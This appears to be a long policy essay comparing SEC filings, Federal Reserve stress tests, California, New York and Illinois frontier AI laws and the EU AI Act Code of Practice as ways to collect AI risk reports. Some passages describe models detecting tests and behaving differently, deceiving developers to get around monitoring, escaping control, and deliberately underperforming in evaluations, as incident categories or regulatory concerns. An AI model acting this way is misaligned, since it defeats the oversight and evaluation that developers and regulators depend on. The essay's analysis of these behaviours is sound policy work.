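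Even so, the text contains information. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, counted words connected with different types of risk, such as financial, legal and tax risk, in companies' Item 1A sections. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they gave a larger share of the section to the type of risk they faced. This pattern wouldn't have appeared if every company had copied the same list. The disclosures were also related to later measures of how risky the shares were and to the companies' value. Because the study only found associations, it can't rule out that investors learned about the same risks from another source.

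Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, studied which wording is useful in companies' risk sections. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the length of the risk section. The market reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk sections, and financial analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. A statement such as "We buy 80 per cent of our chips from one factory in Taiwan" would score well and be useful to an investor, while "We depend on a few suppliers" would score zero.

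The SEC has tried to discourage vague risk disclosures. Since 2020, companies have had to put risks that would apply to any business at the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors", where readers can easily skip them. Companies whose section runs to more than fifteen pages have also had to add a short summary.

In their 2024 annual reports, 56 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, named AI as a risk factor, according to a count cited in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites academic work that found that companies including Netflix, Motorola and Salesforce discuss AI risks only in superficial, boilerplate terms. SEC staff have repeatedly written to companies to ask for more detail.

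#### The proposal to use the same system for AI

Strauss and colleagues want to govern AI partly through these filings, using the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule as a model. The rule requires a public company to report a cyber incident on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce major events, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The company must also describe in every annual report how it manages cyber risk and who on the board oversees it. An event is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh both how likely the event is and how large it would be.

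The proposal has five parts:

- The SEC would publish guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material.
- Form 8-K would get a separate item for AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans, or the sudden loss of another company's model on which a product depends.
- The annual report would get a section on how the company uses AI, who is responsible for it, how it tests its systems and which suppliers it relies on, with computer-readable labels so that analysts can compare companies.
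- The SEC would continue to prosecute misleading claims about AI.
- Congress and the SEC would close the routes by which very large companies avoid public reporting.

The last part matters most for frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when the proposal came out in October 2025, so none of the other reporting duties would have applied to them. The 2012 JOBS Act raised the threshold at which a company must register from 500 shareholders to 2,000, and it excluded employees who received shares as pay from the count. A fund that pools money from many investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count each investor in such a fund and would also make a company register once it had privately raised a certain amount, for example $1 billion.

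To show that current filings are inadequate, one paper analyzed 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies, dated from November 2022 to September 2025. Most concerned business deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. A small language model classified the tone of the filings with enough text, marking 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Very large technology companies filed few, with 14 from Amazon and ten from Microsoft.

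This is decent evidence that companies use the form mainly for good news. It doesn't show how much bad news they held back, because nobody has a list of the AI incidents they should have reported. Strauss and colleagues observe that share prices can't reveal a gap in disclosure either, since prices reflect only what investors know. They look at lawsuits instead, and describe a "near exponential rise" in shareholder class actions over false or misleading statements about AI. Their figures are 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 for part of 2025, which seems too little data to support that description.

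The main dispute is over what should trigger a report. Strauss and colleagues prefer triggers based on effects on a company's operations, customers and finances to triggers based on what they call "abstract" capabilities, because courts, boards and investors already understand such effects. They have a point, since a judge can more easily tell whether an outage cost a company a tenth of its revenue than whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. They also argue that investors would reward good risk management with cheaper capital.

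But investors can lose only what they invested, while most of the damage from a severe accident would fall on other people. In the invented cyber test, the finding that novices can break into a network with a model's help might not affect the developer's earnings, or might even increase sales to security firms. A rule that applies only after a material effect on the business would also come too late for a disaster that isn't preceded by smaller ones. This system suits a bank that uses AI to approve loans much better than it suits the company that trained the model.

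Two features of Item 1A would carry over to developer risk reports. First, companies can be sued for what they leave out, which gives them a reason to check their own filings. Second, the specificity of a filing can be measured. A regulator could run Hope, Hu and Lu's specificity measure on developers' reports in an afternoon and send back those with hardly any numbers, dates or names. Developers would soon learn to add a few, so the measure would only work as a first filter. The definition of materiality shouldn't carry over unless the law bases it on what matters to people who might be harmed, rather than to a reasonable investor.

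### One recession for every bank

The Federal Reserve's stress tests produce comparable results because the Fed does the analysis itself. It tests every large bank against the same hypothetical severe recession. In the 2025 version, unemployment rose to 10 per cent, house prices fell by a third and commercial property prices fell by 30 per cent. Banks send in detailed data on their loans and investments. The Fed then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters, and publishes how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) each bank would have left. A bank that does badly must then hold more capital.

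The tests began during the financial crisis. In May 2009 the government published results for nineteen named banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Investors had feared that some of the banks were hiding far larger shortfalls, so a believable figure for each bank helped to calm them, even when it showed that the bank needed more capital.

An ordinary event study can miss the information in later tests because it averages price movements across banks. If one bank's shares rise by 3 per cent on the day and another's fall by 3 per cent, the average is zero. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, therefore measured the size of each abnormal return and ignored its direction. They found unusually large price movements and unusually heavy trading around the disclosures, with stronger effects for riskier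 banks and those with more debt. They found no evidence that the tests had led private analysts to do less work of their own. Hirtle and Kovner worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so they were examining their own institution's work, but the share prices are public and anybody can repeat the calculation.

*Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2014) describes four harms that publishing even informative results can do. Banks lend to each other partly because they don't know which of them is weakest, and a published ranking could break up this mutual insurance. Bank managers may choose investments that look good in the test over ones that are good for the bank. Investors may overreact to an official number because each expects the others to react. Traders may stop gathering their own information, so supervisors would learn less from market prices.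 Goldstein and Sapra still favour disclosure overall because it makes the financial system more stable, but they treat these harms as a reason to choose its form carefully.

The second drawback is the most serious one for AI. A developer can train a model on material that resembles a known test, and the score will improve even if the model is no safer. A model might also detect the test and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise with the mortgages in a bank stress test. The first drawback has a rough parallel in AI, though the danger would come from criminals who learn which company's safeguards are weakest rather than from nervous lenders.

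Banks and regulators are now debating how much the Fed should reveal about its stress tests. For years the Fed described its models only in outline, partly so that banks couldn't tailor their holdings to them. In December 2024, banking associations sued, arguing that the Fed was using these models to set legal requirements without giving the public a proper chance to comment. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years so that its capital requirement would change less from year to year. In October it proposed publishing the models in detail and taking comments on them and on the yearly scenarios, including the one for 2026. Governor Michael Barr, who had previously led the Fed's bank supervision, opposed the October proposal because he thought it would weaken the tests.

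The banks' complaint is reasonable, since a company can't easily challenge a secret formula that costs it billions. An AI regulator would face the same objection if its tests could delay a release. It could perhaps publish its method and scoring rules but keep the test questions secret and replace them every year. The Fed can't keep as much secret once it has announced the hypothetical recession used in its stress tests.

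AI regulators could most usefully borrow the division of labour from bank stress tests, in which companies supply the access and data, the regulator does the analysis, and the public sees a result for each named company. Regulators could also give every developer the same scenario. But they would not have models like the Fed's, which rest on decades of records of which borrowers stopped paying and how much lenders lost, because nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. A regulator could find out whether a model helps novices break into a replica hospital network, but it would have to guess how many would try to break into a real one.

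## The state laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois let AI developers assess themselves and require the larger ones to send a state agency summaries of some of the results. No American state analyses developers' data itself, whereas the Federal Reserve does analyse banks' data. The three states also require a yearly state report. California's will cover serious incidents, while the New York and Illinois agencies may write about anything relevant to the safety of frontier models.

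| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
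| First yearly state report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Subject of that report | Incidents | Incidents and anything else relevant | Incidents and anything else relevant |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three texts share long passages word for word. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025. The New York and Illinois legislatures based their own texts on it.

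### Who has to file

In all three states, a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in a transparency report when they release a model, and send summaries about internal use to the state. A smaller frontier developer's transparency report needs only seven items, none of them about danger: a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

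Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each of the three laws applies only to large developers, so it isn't clear what would happen to a smaller developer that didn't report an incident.

The revenue test spares start-ups much paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell could train the world's most capable model, use it only inside the company, and not have to send the state any risk summaries. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They accepted that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

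California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the Legislature. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that. The review is useful because a fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper, and it could miss a dangerous model that someone trained efficiently.

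### What California receives and what it publishes

Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

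- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The hypothetical test in which seven out of ten novices broke into a replica network seems to fall outside this definition. Help from a model counts only if it concerns those four kinds of weapon, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A developer could therefore legally omit the result from its summaries. The result would be much harder to omit if the model had broken in by itself. This distinction is odd, because a criminal using a capable model could do just as much damage to a hospital as a model acting alone.

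The act sets no length, format or minimum content for the summaries. The words "any assessment" also leave the developer to decide how much there is to summarise. The one constraint is that the developer must describe in its published safety framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the state can fine it for not following that framework.

Developers file both the summaries and incident reports through an online portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The act exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. The Legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

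The yearly report from the Office of Emergency Services doesn't make up for this secrecy. It has to cover only the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous report, so the office doesn't have to include anything from the summaries. The act also requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. It lets the office pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't include the summaries in that list.

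A developer could therefore describe a growing danger in four summaries a year, and the public and the legislators who wrote the law might not hear of it. The act does not expressly forbid the office from adding a general paragraph about the summaries to its report, but the limits on access would give a cautious official a good reason to leave it out.

The part about incidents may also contain little. If no incident qualifies in a given year, one sentence will satisfy the law. If one or two qualify, the office will struggle to anonymise them, because the industry is so small and combining two incidents doesn't hide much.

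The office sends the report to the Legislature and the Governor. In August 2026, California's online list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gave 1 January 2027 as the first due date and showed that no report had been filed yet.

Starting on the same date, California's Department of Technology must also report each year on its review of the definitions, and the Attorney General must report anonymised and aggregated information about complaints from developers' employees. So the state will produce three reports a year on frontier AI, and it doesn't have to use the developers' risk assessments in any of them.

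### What counts as a critical safety incident

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost exactly. An event qualifies if it meets any one of the definition's four criteria.

| What happens | Must someone die or suffer injury? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because more than $1 billion of property damage can be enough |
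| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes |
| A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In California, a developer has to report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to a death or an injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the state, the report might therefore not be required until someone had been hurt or killed, when it would be of little use as a warning.

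The part of the definition that covers loss of control has the same weakness. If a model escaped from a test and broke into several companies, but nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report a loss of control. It might have to report deception, but only if the model had also deceived the developer. The definition excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but deception in another test, such as one of programming skill, can still count.

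The developer is the first to judge whether the deception shows a materially increased risk. Two companies could see the same behaviour and reach different conclusions in good faith, so a yearly count of incidents would be hard to interpret. A rise might mean that models had become more deceptive, or only that one company had become more careful.

The part of California's SB 53 that protects employees has a second version of the definition. This version also counts unauthorised access to the weights that causes property damage, and it covers foundation models below the computing threshold. The difference could confuse a company's lawyers, but it doesn't widen the duty to report.

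California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait to finish an internal investigation before reporting. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

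The report can be very short. The state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in the reporting mechanism, whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't ask for the cause or what the developer has changed since.

### New York's office and its freer report

Many descriptions of New York's RAISE Act are out of date. The state adopted an earlier version in 2025, but bill S 8828, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the operative part of that version and replaces it with text close to California's law. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on 27 March that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill.

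The new version creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in New York. Large developers fund the office, and the department sets each developer's share. They can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its contacts for officials, and its main owners, which for a private company means anyone who owns 5 per cent or more.

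The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. The act doesn't require it to publish anything else about named companies, and the list contains no information about risk. But the list also lets the public see who hasn't filed, which is more than they can learn from California's confidential system.

Developers send the office the same summaries about internal use as in California, with two useful differences. The office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. It may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The act is meant to exempt the summaries from public-records requests, but the exemption cites section 1421, which covers safety frameworks and transparency reports, instead of section 1422, which requires the summaries. A court would probably overlook this error.

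#### What the yearly report may contain

From 2028, the office must produce a yearly report with four parts:

- anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents
- any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models
- recommended changes to the act, if it has any
- developments relevant to the act's purposes

Only the information about incidents has to be anonymised. In the rest of the report, the office could name a developer, compare two safety frameworks, or describe what the summaries have in common. The report can't include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or anything that another law prohibits. Companies would argue about where those limits lie. They might also argue that a summary filed in confidence shouldn't appear in a published report in any form,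 although the exemption covers requests for the filings and doesn't mention conclusions that officials draw from them.

New York's version is much closer to a public risk report than California's, but its content depends on the office that writes it. The act lets the office include whatever it considers relevant, so it could comply with a few paragraphs if it considers very little relevant. The European Board for Digital Services has a stronger mandate and has still declined to rank the risks. New York's office will have less experience, and it will cover so few companies that the phrase "some providers" would do little to conceal which ones it means.

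The public may not be able to demand a copy of the yearly report. The office sends it to the Governor and to legislative leaders and committee members, but the act doesn't require the office to publish it. Another provision exempts "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity" from public-records requests. In context, this seems to mean developers' incident reports and risk summaries, but the wording is broad enough to cover the yearly report. The office could settle the matter by posting the report on its website.

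#### What the office could add by rule

New York's office also has broader power to make rules than California's Office of Emergency Services, which can make them only to designate equivalent federal standards for incident reporting. The codified section, the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), allows New York's office to adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include reporting what happened after an incident and sending safety frameworks to the office.

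The office could use this power to fix several weaknesses in the text borrowed from California. It could set a standard form for the summaries, so that every developer describes its tests in the same way, and ask for the kind of technical annex that Delaney and colleagues recommend. It could perhaps also require developers to publish part of their summaries themselves.

Requiring publication would be the hardest of these to defend in court. The act expressly provides for confidential filing, so a developer could argue that a rule can't publish what the legislature meant to keep confidential. The office would reply that the same act mentions publication requirements. A better form for the confidential summaries would raise fewer objections and would let the office compare them when it writes the yearly report.

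### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois kept most of the common text, including New York's disclosure statement, public list of filers and broad yearly report. It didn't give its agency New York's general power to add reporting duties by rule. It also requires developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, which should make companies easier to compare.

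Its main addition is that every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

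The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may forbid note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for instructions on making a pathogen, but a ban on notes would make it much harder to audit a long set of test records.

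The audit report has to describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the developer could improve
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- who did the audit, what conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them
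- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor used

The audit checks compliance with a section that, among other things, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes that ban seriously would have to examine the evidence behind the developer's claims. For example, if a developer found that a model could break into a defended network by itself, but wrote in its transparency report that the model showed "some cyber capability", the auditor could ask for the test records and decide whether the phrase was misleading.

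It is hard to predict how often auditors will do this. The act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. Accountants have spent decades agreeing on how to check a company's accounts, but there is no equally settled way to check a claim that a model is safe. The first auditors may prefer questions with clear answers, such as whether the developer published an updated framework within 30 days of changing it.

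Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The public therefore doesn't have to wait for the state's yearly report or rely on one agency's editorial choices. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow.

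The Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General also get the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the act gives it to them "with redactions". The Illinois officials enforcing the law therefore have no clear right under the act to read what the developer blacks out, whereas under the European system for online platforms, regulators receive the full text and only the public version is redacted. The Illinois act does exempt unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to have some of them. The Attorney General might obtain others in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

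The Illinois agency's yearly report begins in 2029 and has the same four parts as New York's. By then the agency should have at least a year of audits to draw on. It doesn't have to use them, and the European Board left audit findings out of its 2026 chapter on risks. But a comparison of the auditors' criticisms of named developers would give readers information that no company could easily produce about its competitors.

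### Employees as a check on the filings

An employee who helped write a risk summary is well placed to know whether it is misleading. California and Illinois have whistleblower protections for such employees. New York's act has none (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so employees there must rely on general employment law.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the act or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

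The protection for reporting violations is more useful for risk reports. Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model repeatedly helped testers past the hardest steps in making a pathogen, and managers then change this to "limited assistance" in a summary. The researcher could take the original result to the Attorney General without having to prove that a disaster was likely.

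In court, the employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then meet a higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. The employee can ask for a temporary order while the case continues and can recover legal fees if they win.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. They must give the person who complained monthly updates, and share complaints and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the complaint accuses. The Illinois law and California's SB 53 both contain these requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as an improvement on California's law. Illinois does add the option of complaining to its emergency agency. In California, the protected route for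 complaints leads to the Attorney General, while the risk summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, so the state could notice a contradiction between a complaint and a summary only if someone brought the two together.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have gaps. They cover only employees "responsible" for the risk of incidents, which may exclude an engineer who trains models and accidentally discovers a false summary. An excluded engineer would have to use California's older, more general whistleblower law. The SB 53 protections also don't cover contractors, although developers often use outside specialists for testing, and they don't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

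### How California's law became so light

SB 53 followed a much more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and favoured transparency, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events.

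SB 53 was supposed to turn these recommendations into law. It lost a good deal on the way, as legislators made changes to satisfy opponents. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists them:

| | Earlier in the bill's life | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
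| Largest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General could make rules | Department of Technology makes recommendations |
| Contractors who report problems | Protected | Not protected |

The committee called the result a "very light-touch approach", but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups opposed it unless legislators made further changes. Anthropic supported it, along with civil society, labour and AI safety groups. The committee warned that some of them might not have had time to react to the latest amendments, which had appeared the week before.

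There is a reasonable case for a light law. Nobody knows yet which tests best predict a catastrophe, so a legislature that prescribed them in 2025 might have made developers spend years on the wrong ones. The legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Their approach lets developers keep using their existing methods but holds them accountable if they fail to follow them. A more demanding bill might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was. Other states can also build on a modest law. Within a year of Newsom's signature, New York had added an office with rulemaking power to the same basic text, and Illinois had added the audits that California dropped.

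Critics can answer that California makes developers describe their methods without making them use good ones. The committee says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer with a weak framework can comply more easily than one with a strict framework, because it has made fewer promises that it could break. The fines are also small. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and it is negligible for the biggest developers. Embarrassment might matter more than fines, but confidential summaries don't expose developers to it.

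The caution about prescribing tests is easier to defend than the secrecy. If the point of a disclosure law is to collect evidence before writing stricter rules, legislators need to see some of that evidence. California could have kept the short summaries and the free choice of methods, and still required the Office of Emergency Services to review what it received and describe it in general terms every year, with almost no added burden on developers.

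### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Developers who want to challenge a reporting law can cite *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a recent successful challenge to an earlier California law on social media.

That law, AB 587, required large social media companies to send the Attorney General two reports a year on their content rules, which the Attorney General would publish. Companies had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how they enforced their rules on these categories. X Corp., which owned the social network X, sued in 2023. A federal district court refused to block the law, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the parts about these categories were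 probably unconstitutional. California settled the case in early 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts.

The outcome depended on which legal test applied. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer's advertisements, the government can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The Ninth Circuit thought the social media reports went well beyond this. A company that says what counts as hate speech or disinformation takes a position on a contested political question, and California was making companies do so in categories the state had chosen. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. California's law failed because the state could have made companies more transparent without demanding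 so much.

Most parts of the AI laws are easier to defend legally than AB 587 was. Release dates and the number of testers who broke into a network are facts about a product. A notice that a model has injured someone resembles the accident reports that many industries already file. The ban on misleading statements is close to ordinary fraud law, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects honest mistakes. Developers also write their own safety frameworks, so the state has less control over the terms they use than it had under AB 587.

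The summaries of catastrophic risk are more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge, because judging whether a model might one day evade human control is partly forecasting, and experts disagree sharply about it. A developer that considers the idea science fiction could argue that the state is forcing it to discuss its product in someone else's terms. The state could answer that it requires only a summary of the company's own assessments, and that the company may write that it found no such risk. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also easier to defend than an interest in how a website moderates political arguments.

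Where a summary appears could also matter. AB 587 reports were meant for publication, whereas the internal-use summaries go to a few officials in confidence, so the company isn't forced to deliver a message to the public. This secrecy is why California's system is so uninformative, but it may also make the system easier to defend. The summaries in transparency reports lack this advantage, as do the audit reports that Illinois developers must post on their own websites.

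A yearly report in the government's own words largely avoids the compelled-speech problem, because the First Amendment doesn't stop a government from giving its own opinion. New York's office could write that it finds a developer's safeguards weak without making the developer say so. It would still have to respect the limits on disclosing trade secrets and security information.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling should affect how regulators design their forms. It binds federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, and it came at an early stage of one case, so its reach is uncertain. But a question such as "How many of your testers succeeded, and how many succeeded without the model?" is legally much safer than "Explain your position on the loss of human control". It would also produce answers that an agency could compare. An American copy of the European Union's rules for platforms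 would be harder to defend in court. Those rules require companies to assess harm to public debate, which is very close to what the Ninth Circuit wouldn't let California require.

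## Model reports under the European Union's AI Act

The American state laws let developers decide how much to write about their models' risks. In the European Union, developers that sign a code of practice under the AI Act agree to give their test results, scoring methods and samples of their models' output to the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The public sees much less of this material.

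### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, sets out the legal duties. A provider, the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market, must test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using the model. The European Commission's summary adds duties to report serious incidents and keep the model secure against cyberattack.

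The AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than the rules for platforms do. Under the definition attached to *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread widely. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the Act has no equivalent of their revenue test. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the code's drafting wrote that they had expected the duties to reach only about five to fifteen companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold or also considering what models can do.

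The reports come from the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 itself doesn't mention a regular risk report. Signing the code is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under the European Union's *Article 55*, a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which may not include regular reports. The large platforms, by contrast, must complete their yearly assessments.

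### What goes into a Model Report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls the developer's filing a Safety and Security Model Report. In one part, the developer describes the model's architecture, training, abilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models. The developer also explains how people use the model, including any use in building, supervising or testing other models, and provides a specification of how the model should behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message).

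The risk analysis must include more evidence than any of the American summaries. The developer must provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", along with the tasks, the scoring and any comparison with human performance. In the hypothetical cyber test, the developer would have to report the novices' success rates with and without the model, which a developer in California could legally leave out.

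Vague wording would also be easier to catch. Samwald and colleagues require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. An official who reads that the model gave "some help" can look at what it told the testers. The developer must also explain how it elicited the model's best performance, and compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model. That makes lazy testing harder to hide, although it can't prove that a model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

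The developer's safety framework normally divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. In the report, the developer has to justify going ahead by explaining why the risk is acceptable, how much margin it left for errors such as weak tests, and what could make its argument fail. It also describes how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

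The list of things that could make the argument fail may be the most useful part for a regulator. If a company writes that its model is safe as long as nobody steals the weights, a later theft undermines the argument and the company has to update its report.

However, developers choose their own tiers and can express a risk as a probability, a score or a word such as "moderate". One company may therefore call a risk "moderate" that another would call "critical". The platforms' ratings had the same weakness, but under the AI Act the regulator also gets the underlying results and could rate them itself.

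The developer describes every safeguard it uses, how well each one resists attempts to get around it, and where each one falls short. It also states which attackers its security is meant to stop, including malicious employees, and how it protects the model from them.

The report includes any available findings from independent evaluators and security reviewers. If no outsider took part in the testing, the developer has to show why the Code allowed that. Samwald and colleagues also want outside evaluators to have free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as an approved reference model or safer. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and they normally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluators could therefore publish information that the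 AI Office has to keep confidential.

Developers must also describe how they plan to improve the model over the next six months and how its successors may differ. They report discoveries that could change the risks more broadly, such as a much more efficient architecture or signs that a model's written reasoning is becoming harder for people to follow. In the safety framework, which they file separately, developers estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far.

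### When the reports arrive

The Code ties most deadlines to the release of models, with a few fixed intervals as a backstop.

| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| At least two weeks before a model goes on the market | Confirms its safety framework, and gives the AI Office a full copy within five business days of confirming it |
| By the time the model goes on the market | Files the Model Report |
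| When something materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Updates the report within a reasonable time |
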